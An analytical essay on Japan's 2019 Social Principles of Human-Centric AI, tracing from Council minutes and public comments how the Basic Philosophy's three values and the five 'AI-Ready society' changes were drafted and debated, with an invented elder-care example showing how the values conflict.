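# The Basic Philosophy and the "AI-Ready Society" in Japan's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

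## What the 2019 document is and how it links AI to Society 5.0 and the SDGs

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (the Social Principles) are the Japanese government's statement of what artificial intelligence should be for and how society should prepare for it. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of cabinet ministers under the Chief Cabinet Secretary, adopted them on 29 March 2019 (Japanese original: *人間中心の AI 社会原則*, 2019). The Social Principles are not a law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, lists them as active and non-binding in its register of AI policies (*Social Principles of Human-centric AI*, 2025). They matter because other policy builds on them. For example, the House of Councillors, the upper house of parliament, named them as the basis for AI research and use in a resolution on a later AI bill (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*).

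In December 2018 Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association, one of the experts who wrote the Social Principles, asked whether the document resembled a constitution, a law or just a guideline, and whether anyone who broke it could face a penalty. The chair, University of Tokyo professor Osamu Sudoh, replied that it was like a constitution only in that it stated ideals. He said it had no binding force and the hope was that others would write guidelines to reflect it. The exchange is in the Cabinet Office's minutes of the eighth meeting, *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018).

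Sudoh had reason to be clear because two weeks earlier the business daily Nikkei had run a front-page story with talk of legislation and of holding companies accountable, which led to worried enquiries. He told the members that neither the government nor the chair had any such plan. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the panel, concluded from the episode that the wording on privacy and accountability needed special care, since people read a statement of ideals as a list of duties.

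The official English version of the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* moves from the general to the specific. It starts with the Basic Philosophy, which names three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. It then presents the vision of an "AI-Ready society", one that has changed enough to get the most out of AI. Next, it lists seven principles for society, and above all for legislatures and government agencies: human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. The most specific level consists of principles for the development and use of AI, which developers and businesses are to write for themselves.

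That bottom layer is deliberately thin. When the experts discussed the outline in November 2018, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University pointed out that another government panel had already spent a year or two on rules for developers. Rules for society were new, and Hirano wanted the experts to focus on those, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *第７回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). The December draft still listed six examples of developers' principles, but the final text lists none.

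At the same November meeting, Shinichi Urakawa, an insurance executive, asked how the three values were supposed to lead to the vision and the principles, and suggested a diagram. The final text includes a diagram that stacks the layers and lists the contents of each, without showing which values lead to which principles. Anyone arguing from sustainability to fair competition, for example, therefore has to supply the reasoning that connects them.

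### How the Council wrote it

The expert panel that wrote the text met eight times in 2018 as the Review Council. Small teams of members wrote the chapters between the November and December meetings, and the secretariat (the Cabinet Office officials who served the panel) published the draft at the end of the year. Public comment ran from 15 January to 14 February 2019. The next day, the government re-established the panel as the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, to propose the text to the ministers. The founding decision is the Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」の設置について* (2019). The secretariat explained that it wanted the principles to become the unified view of the whole government.

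The comment round brought 115 comments, 23 from eight individuals and 92 from ten organisations. The secretariat reported these figures on 28 February, at the Council's only meeting on the comments. The organisations named were largely technology firms and their associations, including Intel, Fujitsu, IBM Japan, Salesforce, the software lobby BSA and the electronics association JEITA. Most organisations supported the text as a whole. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), show that members went through the secretariat's changes line by line and reversed several of them. They ran out of time, left the open points to the chair and vice-chair, and finished by e-mail in March.

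Officials also compared the draft with the ethics guidelines that a European Union expert group was writing at almost the same time. They found the two broadly similar, except that the European draft had no principle of fair competition or of innovation. The secretariat suggested presenting these two principles abroad as Japan's own contribution.

The Council had 25 members, including the chair and the vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. Going by their listed posts, eleven came from companies (among them Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and the start-up Preferred Networks), six from universities and four from public research institutes. One of the eleven, Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan, also held a chair at Keio University. The other four were a practising lawyer, a doctor from the medical association, the head of a deep-learning association and the secretary of a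 group that helps older people with technology. No member is listed as representing a trade union, consumer organisation or local government, which is a gap because the document deals at length with work and with people who struggle to make themselves heard.

Maruyama (2023), in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, ran a quantitative text analysis on the minutes of the eight 2018 meetings to trace when each topic came up. M. Maruyama is not the Council member Hiroshi Maruyama. The data stop before the February 2019 meeting, so the analysis cannot show what the public comments changed.

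### From Japan's problems to the SDGs

Society 5.0 is the government's name for the society it wants after the information society. It would be the fifth stage, following hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. The term entered official policy with the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted in January 2016 to guide research policy for five years. The Cabinet Office's April 2019 slides, *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019), open by defining Society 5.0 as a "human-centred" society that merges cyberspace with physical space, supplies goods and services to everyone according to need, and so combines economic growth with the solution of social problems. The slides give as examples robots and self-driving cars that widen what older and disabled people can do, and AI that sifts through excess information for people.

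The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, from ending poverty to acting on climate change, which the members of the United Nations adopted in 2015 to be met by 2030. Industry was already pairing the SDGs with Society 5.0 before the Council did, as in JEITA's *SDGs・Society 5.0 実現のための人工知能の社会実装に向けて* (2018), a proposal on putting AI to use in society. Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, campaigned under the slogan "Society 5.0 for SDGs", and Kitano led its task force on AI.

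In the Social Principles the argument has four steps:

1. Japan meets the problems of a mature society, such as ageing, labour shortage and rural depopulation, before other countries do.
2. AI helps to solve them.
3. A Japan that solves them with AI, and grows while doing so, has realised Society 5.0.
4. Society 5.0, held up to the world as a model, supports the SDGs.

The science and technology minister, Takuya Hirai, presented the last part in the same order in March 2019. In his slides, *ＡＩ戦略（有識者提案）及び人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）について* (Hirai, 2019), the three values lead to Society 5.0, which leads to the SDGs. The Council offered no evidence for any of the steps, and some are sounder than others.

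Japan's claim to be the first country to face these problems is fair for ageing but weaker for the others. South Korea's birth rate, for example, was already well below Japan's when the Council was writing. The English translation also enlarges the claim by calling Japan the first to "tackle" the problems, where the original Japanese has it as the first to face them. In November, after a trip to Estonia, Sudoh advised the members to drop a line about Japan leading the world, since the Estonians would call it untrue. Officials there had given all public data uniform tags more than a decade earlier. The final text nevertheless has Japan leading the world in building the first AI-Ready society.

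How much AI can help depends on the problem. It can ease a labour shortage by doing work for which no worker is available. It may also keep a clinic or bus line running in a village that is losing its population, though that would not bring the residents back. The Social Principles do not explain how AI would raise the birth rate. AI can also leave a country with too many clerks while it is still short of nurses. At the December meeting, Hatori expected factory assemblers and bank clerks who wanted to keep working to lose their jobs, and Kitano doubted that people in routine jobs could become AI specialists overnight.

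The step to Society 5.0 follows almost by definition. If Society 5.0 means a society that uses AI and related technology to solve social problems while its economy grows, then solving them that way achieves it, and using the label gives no further reason to expect success. Two members saw a related risk in the December draft. Hinae Niori, who ran a start-up, feared readers would take any society built with AI to be Society 5.0. Koichi Hori, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, thought one sentence made AI sound compulsory and could come across as arrogance from AI specialists, since sensors and networks also mattered. The final text names those other technologies and leaves humans to decide what AI is for.

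The link to the SDGs is the loosest of the four, and a public comment drew attention to this. The public-comment draft, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心の AI 社会原則（案）*, called AI a key technology for solving the "17 goals". One commenter objected that the number was misleading because the rest of the text did not deal with all 17. The secretariat struck the number, Kitano agreed, and the final version refers only to the goals. The correction was honest, but it made the claim harder to check. The Social Principles do not identify any goal by number and contain no target or indicator, so readers cannot tell which goals Society 5.0 is supposed to advance, or by how much. The passage on social systems also acknowledges that AI may bring inequality and social exclusion, and reducing inequality is one of the SDGs.

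Fukuoka warned in December that Society 5.0 was a concept the Japanese government was promoting and that few people elsewhere would recognise it. Sudoh agreed. The published draft and the final text both have a footnote at the first mention, describing Society 5.0 as a sustainable, human-centric society where people pursue their own well-being and respect that of others. The footnote explains the term but gives foreign readers no reason to prefer it to the SDGs, which every government already knows.

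A deeper criticism concerned the term "human-centred", which the government uses for both Society 5.0 and its AI principles. Haruo Takeda, chief engineer at Hitachi, declined to use the term when speaking for Japan at a UNESCO forum in Morocco in December 2018. Takeda argued that the idea of putting humans at the centre had damaged everything around the centre, and that this was why people now had to talk about sustainability. Takeda proposed "human-oriented" instead, with future generations in mind. Ataka had made a similar point in November, citing Jared Diamond's book *Collapse* to argue that societies such as the Maya had ruined themselves without ill intent, by doing what seemed good for people. Ataka wanted to keep the term but asked that it cover people three centuries from now.

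Sudoh, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, replied that human beings have limited foresight and that AI might help them see further. This answers only part of the objection, because a society must still decide to care about the distant future before better forecasts can help. The Council kept "human-centric" in the title and addressed the objection through the value of sustainability.

### What counts as AI

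The Council treats AI as "highly complex information systems in general" rather than defining it in the usual way. In the introduction, it quotes two existing definitions, one from the European expert group and one by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, and finds both vague because each relies on the word "intelligent".

Kitano gave the main reason in December. AI has no settled definition and is mostly built into larger systems. If the principles covered AI alone, anyone could escape them by declaring a system not to be AI, which would lead to pointless arguments over labels. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks added that people associate "AI" with machine learning from data, yet AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, used no such data. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN later recalled that an earlier wording had centred on learning from data, and that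 the members widened it because it would have excluded such systems.

Several commenters found the wording too broad and vague. Nakagawa agreed in February that it covered everything, and questioned whether the Council could claim to speak about everything. Urakawa suggested borrowing the European phrase about systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and acting on it. Kitano suggested arguing that almost every advanced system would soon contain some AI, so that the two notions would coincide. The members did not settle the matter at the meeting. The final text keeps the broad wording and explains it.

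The broad definition of AI does little harm in a text without penalties, and the spread of AI into ordinary software since 2019 has supported Kitano's forecast. A statute would need a narrower definition, because a regulator has to know whom it may fine. The introduction to the Social Principles also defines their scope in two different ways. In one sentence they cover complex information systems that include AI technology, but in the next, AI means complex information systems in general. An old railway signalling system with no AI in it falls outside the first version and inside the second. The first is the safer reading because it fits Kitano's reason for the rule, which was to stop people from escaping the principles when AI is only one part of a larger system.

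## The three values and how to test a use of AI against them

The Basic Philosophy is one page long and consists of a short preamble followed by the three values. The ministers of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted the Japanese text, so its wording is authoritative. The Cabinet Office's official English version differs from it in several places.

| Passage | Japanese | Literal sense | Official English |
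|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 人類の公共財として活用 | use AI as a public good of humanity | "use AI for the public good of humanity as a whole" |
| Dignity | 道具として使いこなす | master AI as a tool | "using AI as a tool" |
| Dignity | やりがいのある仕事 | rewarding work | "challenging work" |
| Dignity | 物質的にも精神的にも | materially and spiritually | "physically and mentally" |
| Diversity and Inclusion | 多様な幸せ | diverse happiness | "their own well-being" |
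| Diversity and Inclusion | 一つの有力な道具となりえる | can become one powerful tool | "a technology powerful enough" |

### AI as a public good

According to the preamble, society should not only return the gains from efficiency and convenience to people but also use AI as a public good of humanity to move towards global sustainability. In the December 2018 draft, the phrase "public good of humanity" appeared under Sustainability, with the English gloss "AI for Social Good". Kitano, the vice-chair, asked to move it to the opening paragraph because AI could also promote dignity and inclusion. Kitano also corrected "AI for" to "AI as", according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. The phrase was moved, but the official translation went back to "for".

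A company can use AI for the public good and still sell it only to those who can pay, but AI used as a public good is open to everyone. In the public comment round, one person objected to the term "public good". The commenter said economists reserve it for goods that private suppliers will not provide, because nobody can keep others from using them and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Since AI comes mostly out of private research, the commenter suggested "common asset" instead. The Cabinet Office's compilation of the comments includes the objection, but the Council kept its wording.

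The commenter was right about the economics, since a firm can easily refuse access to its model. The phrase makes more sense as an aim. Applied to a proposed use of AI, it raises the question of who will be able to benefit and who will not. The Council left open how wide access has to be and who should pay for it.

### Dignity

Dignity is the only one of the three values that includes a prohibition. Under it, society should not pursue efficiency and convenience so far that people depend too much on AI, or that someone uses AI to control their behaviour. Instead, people should master AI as a tool and use it to extend their abilities, create more, do rewarding work and live richer lives.

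The word "overly" in front of "dependent" came from Nakagawa, who told the December meeting that people could not avoid depending on AI. Kitano objected that the same sentence opened with a danger, and wanted it to begin with the ways in which AI enhances dignity. (Presenting Keidanren's guide the following February, Kitano explained that a discussion that starts with the harms ends only in "then let's stop".) Nakagawa suggested swapping the two halves. The Council added "overly" but kept the warning first. That order is more useful for anyone applying the text, because the warning is the only part a proposal can fail outright.

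Another change went through without discussion at the meeting. In the December draft, as officials summarised it, the danger was that AI would "rule" people. In the published version, the danger is that AI "is used to control human behavior". The new wording puts the blame on whoever uses the system, such as an employer or a government agency. It fits less well when nobody set out to control anyone, as with a video feed that keeps people watching late into the night.

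Both exclusions also depend on the clause about efficiency and convenience, so on a strict reading they would not cover a government that used AI to control people for political reasons. The human-centric principle, the first of the seven, partly fills this gap because, under it, society should prevent people from misusing AI to manipulate others' decisions.

There is no measure of over-dependence. One practical check is whether the staff could still do the work if the system were switched off for a week. Another is whether they would notice if it gave a wrong answer.

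The positive goals are more demanding in the Japanese text than in the English. To "master" a tool takes skill, so a clerk who passes on whatever the system recommends has not mastered it. The word translated as "physically" means materially, so a system that keeps workers healthy while cutting their pay could meet the English standard but not the Japanese one. "Challenging" is also a poor substitute for "rewarding", since plenty of worthwhile work is not especially difficult. The test of a proposed use is whether the people it affects will be able to do more than before and can still refuse what it suggests.

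### The debate on human intervention

If AI is a tool, its user should presumably be able to stop using it. JEITA, the electronics association, made a cautious version of this point in the comment round. It suggested that, to curb excessive automation, the Council might note, even if only in a footnote, that people should have room to step in where appropriate, depending on how mature the technology was and how it affected society. Officials then proposed saying in the main text that it would be desirable to design systems so that a person could step in and judge. Their proposal left out JEITA's conditions.

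At the February 2019 meeting, an official, Nitta, said the secretariat liked the idea because the European Union's draft guidelines had something similar, such as a stop button for a malfunctioning AI system. Nitta asked the members whether Japan should add the idea to its text or whether the text already covered it.

The Cabinet Office's minutes show that the members opposed it. Urakawa thought the bullet points under the human-centric principle were enough. Nakagawa saw a basic difference between the European and Japanese outlooks. In Nakagawa's view, Europeans still believed that people could fully control AI as a tool, so EU data protection law gave people a right not to be bound by automated profiling. The Council saw AI as something more like an environment, and the Japanese approach was to work with it towards a good result rather than set people against its decisions. Hori mentioned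 research on avoiding aircraft collisions, in which AI usually did better than people. Hatori expected similar cases in medicine and thought the new sentence would be a step backwards.

Kitano argued that once quality-assured systems outperform human judgement at particular tasks, requiring that a person be able to intervene would lead to worse results and eventually cost lives. Kitano had earlier suggested a milder addition, a separate bullet saying that designs should allow intervention in some circumstances. Nobody took up the suggestion, and the Council restored the old wording.

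The aircraft example suits Kitano's argument because everyone agrees on the aim, seconds count, and it is clear afterwards who did better. But people disagree about who should get a place in a nursing home, so there is no agreed measure of accuracy that human involvement could reduce. The argument also works mainly against a blanket rule, which JEITA had not proposed, and a stop button need not slow a system down until someone presses it.

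Urakawa's point is even weaker. The closest bullet requires people to judge and decide for themselves how to use AI. This helps the doctor or official who uses the system, but not the patient or benefit claimant whose case it decides.

Earlier in the same meeting, the Council had also weakened its own position by restoring a warning that AI cannot always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks. Officials had softened the warning, and Tomoyuki Higuchi of the Institute of Statistical Mathematics objected, fearing that people who trusted AI blindly would use it beyond its abilities. If AI cannot cope with some rare events, someone or something else has to take over when they happen.

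A town or company may build in a human override, but no sentence in the text requires one.

Nakagawa's doubts about AI as a controllable tool are hard to reconcile with the Dignity value, under which people should master AI as such a tool. These doubts carry more weight now than in 2019, because an AI agent of 2026 takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out using other software, often with nobody approving each step. "Tool" describes such an agent poorly, but it still works as a demand that the people in charge choose the goal, be able to find out what the agent did, and be able to take the job back. They may decide how to use the agent only once, at the start, and that decision may cover hundreds of later choices. Under the human-centric principle, developers, providers and users share responsibility for the results "depending on the nature of the problem", which gives little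 help when an agent does something that none of them chose.

### Dignity as a result and as a right

JILIS, a research institute on information law, asked the Council to delete the reference to rewarding work, but the Council kept it. JILIS saw a logical gap between having such work and having one's dignity respected, and it noted that AI might eliminate some jobs.

The Social Principles describe dignity by its results, such as creativity and a rich life, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights treats people as born equal in dignity, whatever they go on to achieve. A woman with advanced dementia may never work or create anything again. If dignity is judged by results alone, it is hard to explain what would be wrong with a system that treated her like a parcel.

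The human-centric principle supplies most of what is missing. It begins by prohibiting any use of AI that infringes the fundamental human rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. Japan's constitution requires respect for all people as individuals, including the woman with dementia. The principles on privacy and fairness also forbid certain violations of dignity. A reader who stops at the Basic Philosophy will miss these protections.

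The members argued in December over whether to mention the constitution. The secretariat had first listed particular rights. Hori replaced the list with a reference to the constitution, because people might take a list to mean that other rights could be infringed. Sudoh then added "of Japan" to specify which constitution. Kitano objected that the idea of human rights might widen over time, while Japan's constitution was almost impossible to amend.

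Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, described two options for the wording. The text could refer to "the constitution and international standards". Readers in each country would think of their own constitution, and treaties would cover rights it did not list, such as privacy in Japan. Or the text could say only "fundamental human rights". That would cause fewer disputes, but a government could then claim that preserving national unity was a human right. Fukuoka, the lawyer, preferred the shorter wording because a totalitarian state's constitution might omit religious freedom, and the principles should not appear to accept that.

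Ohya's first option was adopted. It addresses Fukuoka's concern as long as "and" means that either source is enough to protect a right. If a right had to appear in both, a bad constitution could still reduce the list of protected rights. The translators then brought back part of the problem by writing "the Constitution" with a capital C, which foreign readers will probably take to mean Japan's. This principle and the three values read the same in the public-comment draft, so the comments changed neither.

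### Diversity and Inclusion

This value describes an ideal in which people with different backgrounds, values and ways of thinking pursue different kinds of happiness, while society accommodates them and creates something new as a result. It contains no prohibition. In February, in connection with Keidanren's guide, Kitano gave examples of people who might benefit: foreign workers in Japan, parents at home with a small child, older and disabled people, and people living far from the cities.

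"Diverse happiness" is a more demanding standard than "well-being", a term that can lead people to measure everyone on one scale. A job-matching service that ranks vacancies by pay may raise the average on such a scale and still be useless to someone who wants a job with short hours near a sick parent. Evaluators of a proposed use of AI should therefore ask whose idea of a good life the designers built in, and whether people with a different idea can use the system on their own terms.

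The Japanese text also claims less for AI, which it says "can become one powerful tool" for approaching the ideal. This leaves room to ask whether something other than AI, such as an interpreter or a bus, would help more.

The actual ban on discrimination is in the fairness principle. It names race, sex, nationality, age, political belief and religion in an open-ended list that does not mention disability. The final text qualifies the ban by requiring fairness to be judged within a system's design concept, as Yutaka Kidawara had suggested. Kidawara, whose institute worked on speech recognition, told the December meeting that people kept asking why its system did not understand their dialect. If fairness meant serving every dialect, no such system could meet the standard.

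This is reasonable for an experimental product but lenient for a public service. A town could buy a telephone assistant designed for standard Japanese and call it fair, even though it could not recognize the speech of the town's oldest residents. Those residents would have a better argument under the Diversity and Inclusion value than under the fairness principle, because the town chose the design.

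### Sustainability

Under the value of sustainability, society should use AI to create a succession of new businesses and solutions, remove social disparities, and become able to deal with climate change and other global environmental problems. The principles also give Japan a duty to contribute by using AI to strengthen its store of science and technology. JILIS wanted the passage on Japan's duty to say instead that AI would speed up scientific progress. Urakawa had the original wording restored in February, explaining that much of what Japanese industry knew was not yet in digital form and that AI could build on this knowledge once it was digitized.

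The document does not explain how these aims fit together. A new business, for example, may make its founders rich and its competitors' workers poor. The December draft warned that AI could put society at risk by creating gaps between regions and incomes, but the published version of this value includes only the hope that AI will close them. It also does not mention the electricity that AI consumes. Anyone testing a proposal should therefore ask separately whether the service can cover its costs, who falls behind because of it, and how it affects emissions, including those from computing.

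Some members understood "sustainability" differently. Urakawa wanted it to mean that society keeps up as AI spreads. Hiroshi Maruyama thought it included coping when an information system that people depend on breaks down. The final value includes neither idea. Under the security principle, however, society should attend to the "sustainability" of AI use and not rely on one or a few AI systems. One commenter could not tell what "sustainability" meant there and guessed that it was about avoiding dependence on a single supplier.

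This value also has to address Takeda's objection that putting humans at the centre had damaged the environment. Takeda had taken the idea from a bestselling work of philosophy and checked it with specialists before using it at the UNESCO forum. JEITA had a similar worry that the title might reassure people who feared AI, but that anyone contrasting humans with other living things or the environment could misread it. JEITA proposed a first-page footnote explaining that the point was to support people, but the Council did not add one.

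Takeda's alternative, an AI society "for all human beings especially for the future ones", covers more people but still only people. The final text has the same limit, since it treats the environment as a problem for society to deal with. Under it, an AI project that harmed wildlife without harming people would be hard to fault unless the damage amounted to a global problem. This view may be defensible, but the Council did not argue for it.

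### When the values conflict

The Social Principles do not specify which value takes priority when two of them conflict. The software association BSA warned in its comments that protecting one ethical principle may weaken another, for instance when a design that makes a system fairer also makes it harder to explain. The wording suggests that human rights rank above the values, since the use of AI "must not" infringe human rights, whereas the values are things that society "should" respect and pursue. It makes sense to rule out options that infringe human rights first, and then weigh the values among the rest.

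In an invented example, a rural town has ten care workers, who each make six 45-minute home visits a day to elderly residents. Sixty people get a daily visit and twenty are on a waiting list. The town buys an AI system that plans the routes, cutting travel and shortening visits to 35 minutes. Each worker can now make eight visits a day, and the waiting list disappears. But residents see a different carer almost every day. Mrs Sato, who is 87, used to have her bath at ten with a carer she knew, but now a stranger arrives at a quarter past seven. If she sends the stranger away, the system marks her as unreliable and moves her down the list.

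The penalty for refusing is the easiest part to judge, because it uses AI to control her behaviour for the sake of efficiency, which Dignity rules out. If it pressures her into accepting intimate care, it may well violate her rights too. The town has to remove the penalty. It should also make sure its staff can still draw up a schedule by hand, or it will depend too much on the system.

The shorter visits and changing carers are harder to judge. Dignity counts against them. So does Diversity and Inclusion, because the system pursues one goal, while some residents care most about when the carer comes and others about which carer it is. Sustainability counts in their favour because the town is short of workers, the carers drive less, and people in outlying hamlets get the same service as those in the centre.

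Efficiency matters here because of the twenty people on the waiting list, who also have dignity and were getting no visits. It is not itself one of the three values, so putting dignity ahead of efficiency does not settle the case.

The town could let each resident fix either the time or the carer and let the system arrange the rest. It could also allow the coordinator to overrule the schedule, though the Social Principles do not require this. Suppose each worker then manages seven 40-minute visits, so that ten people come off the waiting list and ten stay on it. The three values help the town find this option and see its drawbacks, but they cannot settle whether keeping Mrs Sato's familiar carer is worth leaving ten people without visits. The fairness principle calls for open discussion, where necessary, of how AI is used. This would be a good occasion for it, provided the people on the waiting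 list get a say.

To avoid such dilemmas, one commenter wanted to keep AI out of elderly care, childcare and other work where human contact matters, but the Council set no such limit. A ban would have spared Mrs Sato the stranger at a quarter past seven, but it would also have kept all twenty people waiting.

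## The five changes that make a society AI-Ready

A town like Mrs Sato's can use AI well only if its carers understand the system it buys, its records are in a usable form, and somebody can change the rules when they turn out badly. Section 3 of the Social Principles covers conditions of this kind under the name "AI-Ready society".

Footnote 5 of the text that the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted defines the term. A society is AI-Ready if it has made the changes it needs to get the most out of AI and either already benefits from AI or could introduce it immediately if needed. The second possibility, which the official English garbles as "has introduced AI immediately when needed", matters because it means that a village with no use for AI today can still be AI-Ready.

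The footnote gives examples for three of the five changes, omitting social systems and governance. In an AI-Ready society, all individuals know enough about AI to use it at work and in daily life. Companies plan their business on the assumption that they will use AI. In the environment for innovation, all information is digital and in a form that AI can analyse, so that people can build systems and services on it. These are high standards, since they apply to all individuals and all information. The footnote covers only benefits, but the introduction also mentions safety, describing an AI-Ready society as one that can use AI "effectively and safely".

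The footnote was a late addition. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Noriko Kondo, whose group helps older people with technology, told the other members in December 2018 that the term was hard to understand, although the text began and ended with it. Sudoh answered that the secretariat had given them the term. Nitta, speaking for the secretariat, said it conveyed that every field had to change. Nitta did not know whether anyone abroad shared the idea, and offered to explain it in a footnote or a list of questions and answers. The version of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's text released for public comment a few weeks later had neither, so commenters had only the phrase in the introduction to rely on.

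### What are we using AI for?

Section 3 starts with the point that people still have to decide what AI is for, even when machines can manage complicated processes, because some people will use it for bad ends and others will use it badly without noticing. The December draft put the question partly in English, as "AI-Ready for what", until Niori pointed out that ordinary readers would not know what the "what" referred to. It became "What are we using AI for?", and the five changes are meant to prepare society to answer it.

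The official English translation obscures this purpose. In the Cabinet Office's version, Japan is already "advancing technological developments" in the five areas. In the Japanese, people need to think through what form the five should take, while watching how they and the technology affect each other. An unofficial translation of the draft, *Social Principles of Human-centric AI (Draft)* (2019), which the Government of Japan submitted to a United Nations commission, had correctly used "we need to consider". Anyone relying on the official version will read a description of unfinished work as a report of progress, and will think the work is about technology when it is mostly about schools, laws and workplaces.

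Another sentence in the same paragraph was added after Intel asked the Council to state that all five changes were equally essential to Society 5.0. The secretariat wrote "equally important", and the members accepted this in February after Kitano asked where it came from. The sentence seems inconsistent with the passage on people just below, where people's response to AI is "the key" to making full use of it. It makes most sense as a warning that a society cannot make up for a lack of one change with more of another.

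Commenters on Section 3 asked how to put the changes into practice, including how to assess and reward creativity, what to do about education, how to measure bias and what shared data infrastructure might look like. In the Cabinet Office's table of comments, the secretariat replied to all four that they were questions for the AI strategy the government was drafting separately.

### People

People should understand what AI does well and badly. In particular, they should know that its data and algorithms contain bias and that some people will exploit this. The November outline said only that data "may" contain bias. Higuchi objected that data always contain some bias, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, and the word "may" was later removed.

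The text names three kinds of bias in data without giving examples, so the following ones are invented:

- **Statistical bias** arises when the data do not match the people the system will serve. An app that learned to recognise skin diseases from photographs of young adults will do worse with eighty-year-olds.
- **Bias from social conditions** arises when the data are accurate but the society they describe is unfair. If a company has rarely promoted women, a system trained on its personnel files will rate women lower.
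- **Bias from malicious intent** arises when someone distorts the data on purpose. A restaurant owner might post hundreds of fake reviews so that a recommendation system favours the restaurant.

Telling these problems apart matters because they need different remedies. More varied photographs would improve the skin app. More files from the same company would only reinforce what the promotion system has already learned, so somebody has to decide what a fair promotion would look like. Fake reviews are a security problem.

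Hatori had raised a problem similar to the restaurant case. Patients who look up an unfamiliar disease find advertisements from clinics and food companies at the top of the search results. Hatori wanted a way to tell true data from false, but Kitano warned that letting governments decide which information came out could lead to censorship.

The second aim for people is creative and productive work, in which people of every background use AI to carry out their own ideas. In the December draft, AI was to make this possible by releasing them from simple and heavy labour. Kitano objected that some people make their living from such work and are good at it. Ohya suggested limiting the promise to work that people did not want. Later in the meeting, Kitano realized that this would not help, because AI would take over most simple work whether people liked it or not, and robots would do the heavy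 work. People who wanted such jobs might find none. Nakagawa, who had drafted the passage with Hirano, proposed cutting the phrase, and it did not appear in the public draft.

Hatori asked for a sentence on the need to create new jobs, and Kitano asked for one on helping displaced workers find other work within their abilities. Nakagawa replied that the wording on creative and productive work already covered this, and Kitano did not pursue the point. Nakagawa also thought that everyone knew some jobs would disappear and that the text should focus on the future without dwelling on fear.

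That is a reasonable view of tone, but it left a gap. A 58-year-old warehouse worker who loses her job to a robot can read that she should be able to realise her dreams with AI, and the education principle promises her a chance to retrain. But nobody has a duty to support her while she retrains or to ensure that there is a job for her afterwards. The old promise also remains under social systems, where "liberation from simple labor tasks" is an example of a purpose that society already accepts.

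The third aim is to have enough people who can design and build AI systems as well as understand them. Ataka had asked for this in November, and wanted these people to come from the humanities as well as the sciences. Schools, universities and employers are mainly responsible for achieving this aim. Hiroshi Maruyama noticed that the passage mixed up what people should be like with what institutions should do for them. He suggested moving the part about institutions to the next heading, but it stayed where it was.

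You can check a workplace by asking someone who uses an AI system there to describe a kind of case it gets wrong and what they do about it. You can then ask what happened to the people who used to do the task.

### Social systems

Health care, finance, insurance, transport and energy systems should be able to change as AI does. Besides becoming more efficient, they should be able to serve new and more varied purposes and deal with the inequality and exclusion that AI may bring. Hiroshi Maruyama had asked for the wider purposes in November, because some people immediately associate IT with cutting costs.

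In practice, each system needs a flexible design so that it can be extended and connected to others, and all of them need a common infrastructure for using data. For example, a pharmacy's system should be able to read a hospital's prescriptions without a clerk retyping them. The ministries that regulate each sector have to agree on the standards, and the operators have to adopt them even when a closed system would keep their customers from leaving.

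JEITA suggested a footnote with examples, such as a way for developers to tell users who is responsible for an AI system. The secretariat left this and other requests to the AI strategy. In June 2026, commenters on the government's draft AI plan were still asking for infrastructure to link data, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of their views.

Anyone checking a system can ask whether replacing its AI with another supplier's would mean rebuilding everything around it. If so, the design is not flexible. They can also ask who cannot use the new service and what the operator has done for them.

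### Industry

People should be able to turn their ideas into a job or a business. For this, employment and starting a company have to be flexible and open to the world, companies have to compete fairly and allow flexible ways of working, and start-ups have to be able to find investors. Employers and investors are responsible for most of this, under the state's labour and competition rules.

The weak point is the word "flexible". For an engineer it may mean the freedom to work for two companies, but for a cleaner it may mean a contract that the company can end next month. A check should therefore cover whether the engineer can leave to start a company and find work again if it fails, and whether the cleaner has anything to fall back on if the contract ends.

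Intel and BSA asked the Council to add that there should be no barriers to new AI applications and services, and that data should flow freely across borders. The secretariat said it would deal with this under innovation, but the change there was small. In the draft, people could provide data with peace of mind, while in the final text they can provide and circulate it as long as privacy and security are assured. The passage does not mention borders or market barriers.

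The secretariat also tried to put data that "flow across borders" into the innovation principle. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Nakagawa warned in February that the government would be contradicting itself, because Japanese law did not allow personal data to go to countries with weaker protection. The final version refers to using data effectively across borders, with privacy and security as a precondition.

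Both commenters had a commercial interest in open markets, but they had a point about data. A system for diagnosing a rare disease may need data on patients from several countries to have enough cases to learn from. But a patient whose records have gone to a country with weak protection cannot get them back. Letting data move between countries with equal protection, as Nakagawa described, meets most of the need. The request about barriers is harder to accept as it stands, because safety tests for medical software are also barriers.

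### Innovation

Universities, research institutes, companies and the general public should take part in developing, using and evaluating AI. They need data for this, including data from the physical world, in a form that AI can analyse. Ataka insisted that the data also be "fresh", because figures that arrive six months late are useless, and wanted them within two seconds, or half a second if possible. That speed makes sense for traffic data, but historical research doesn't need it.

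Satoshi Sekiguchi of the research institute AIST added that data is wasted if nobody has a network fast enough to access it. People who provide data should also benefit from it, and privacy and security should be good enough that they provide it willingly. Whoever holds the data, often a company or public office, therefore has to organize and protect it.

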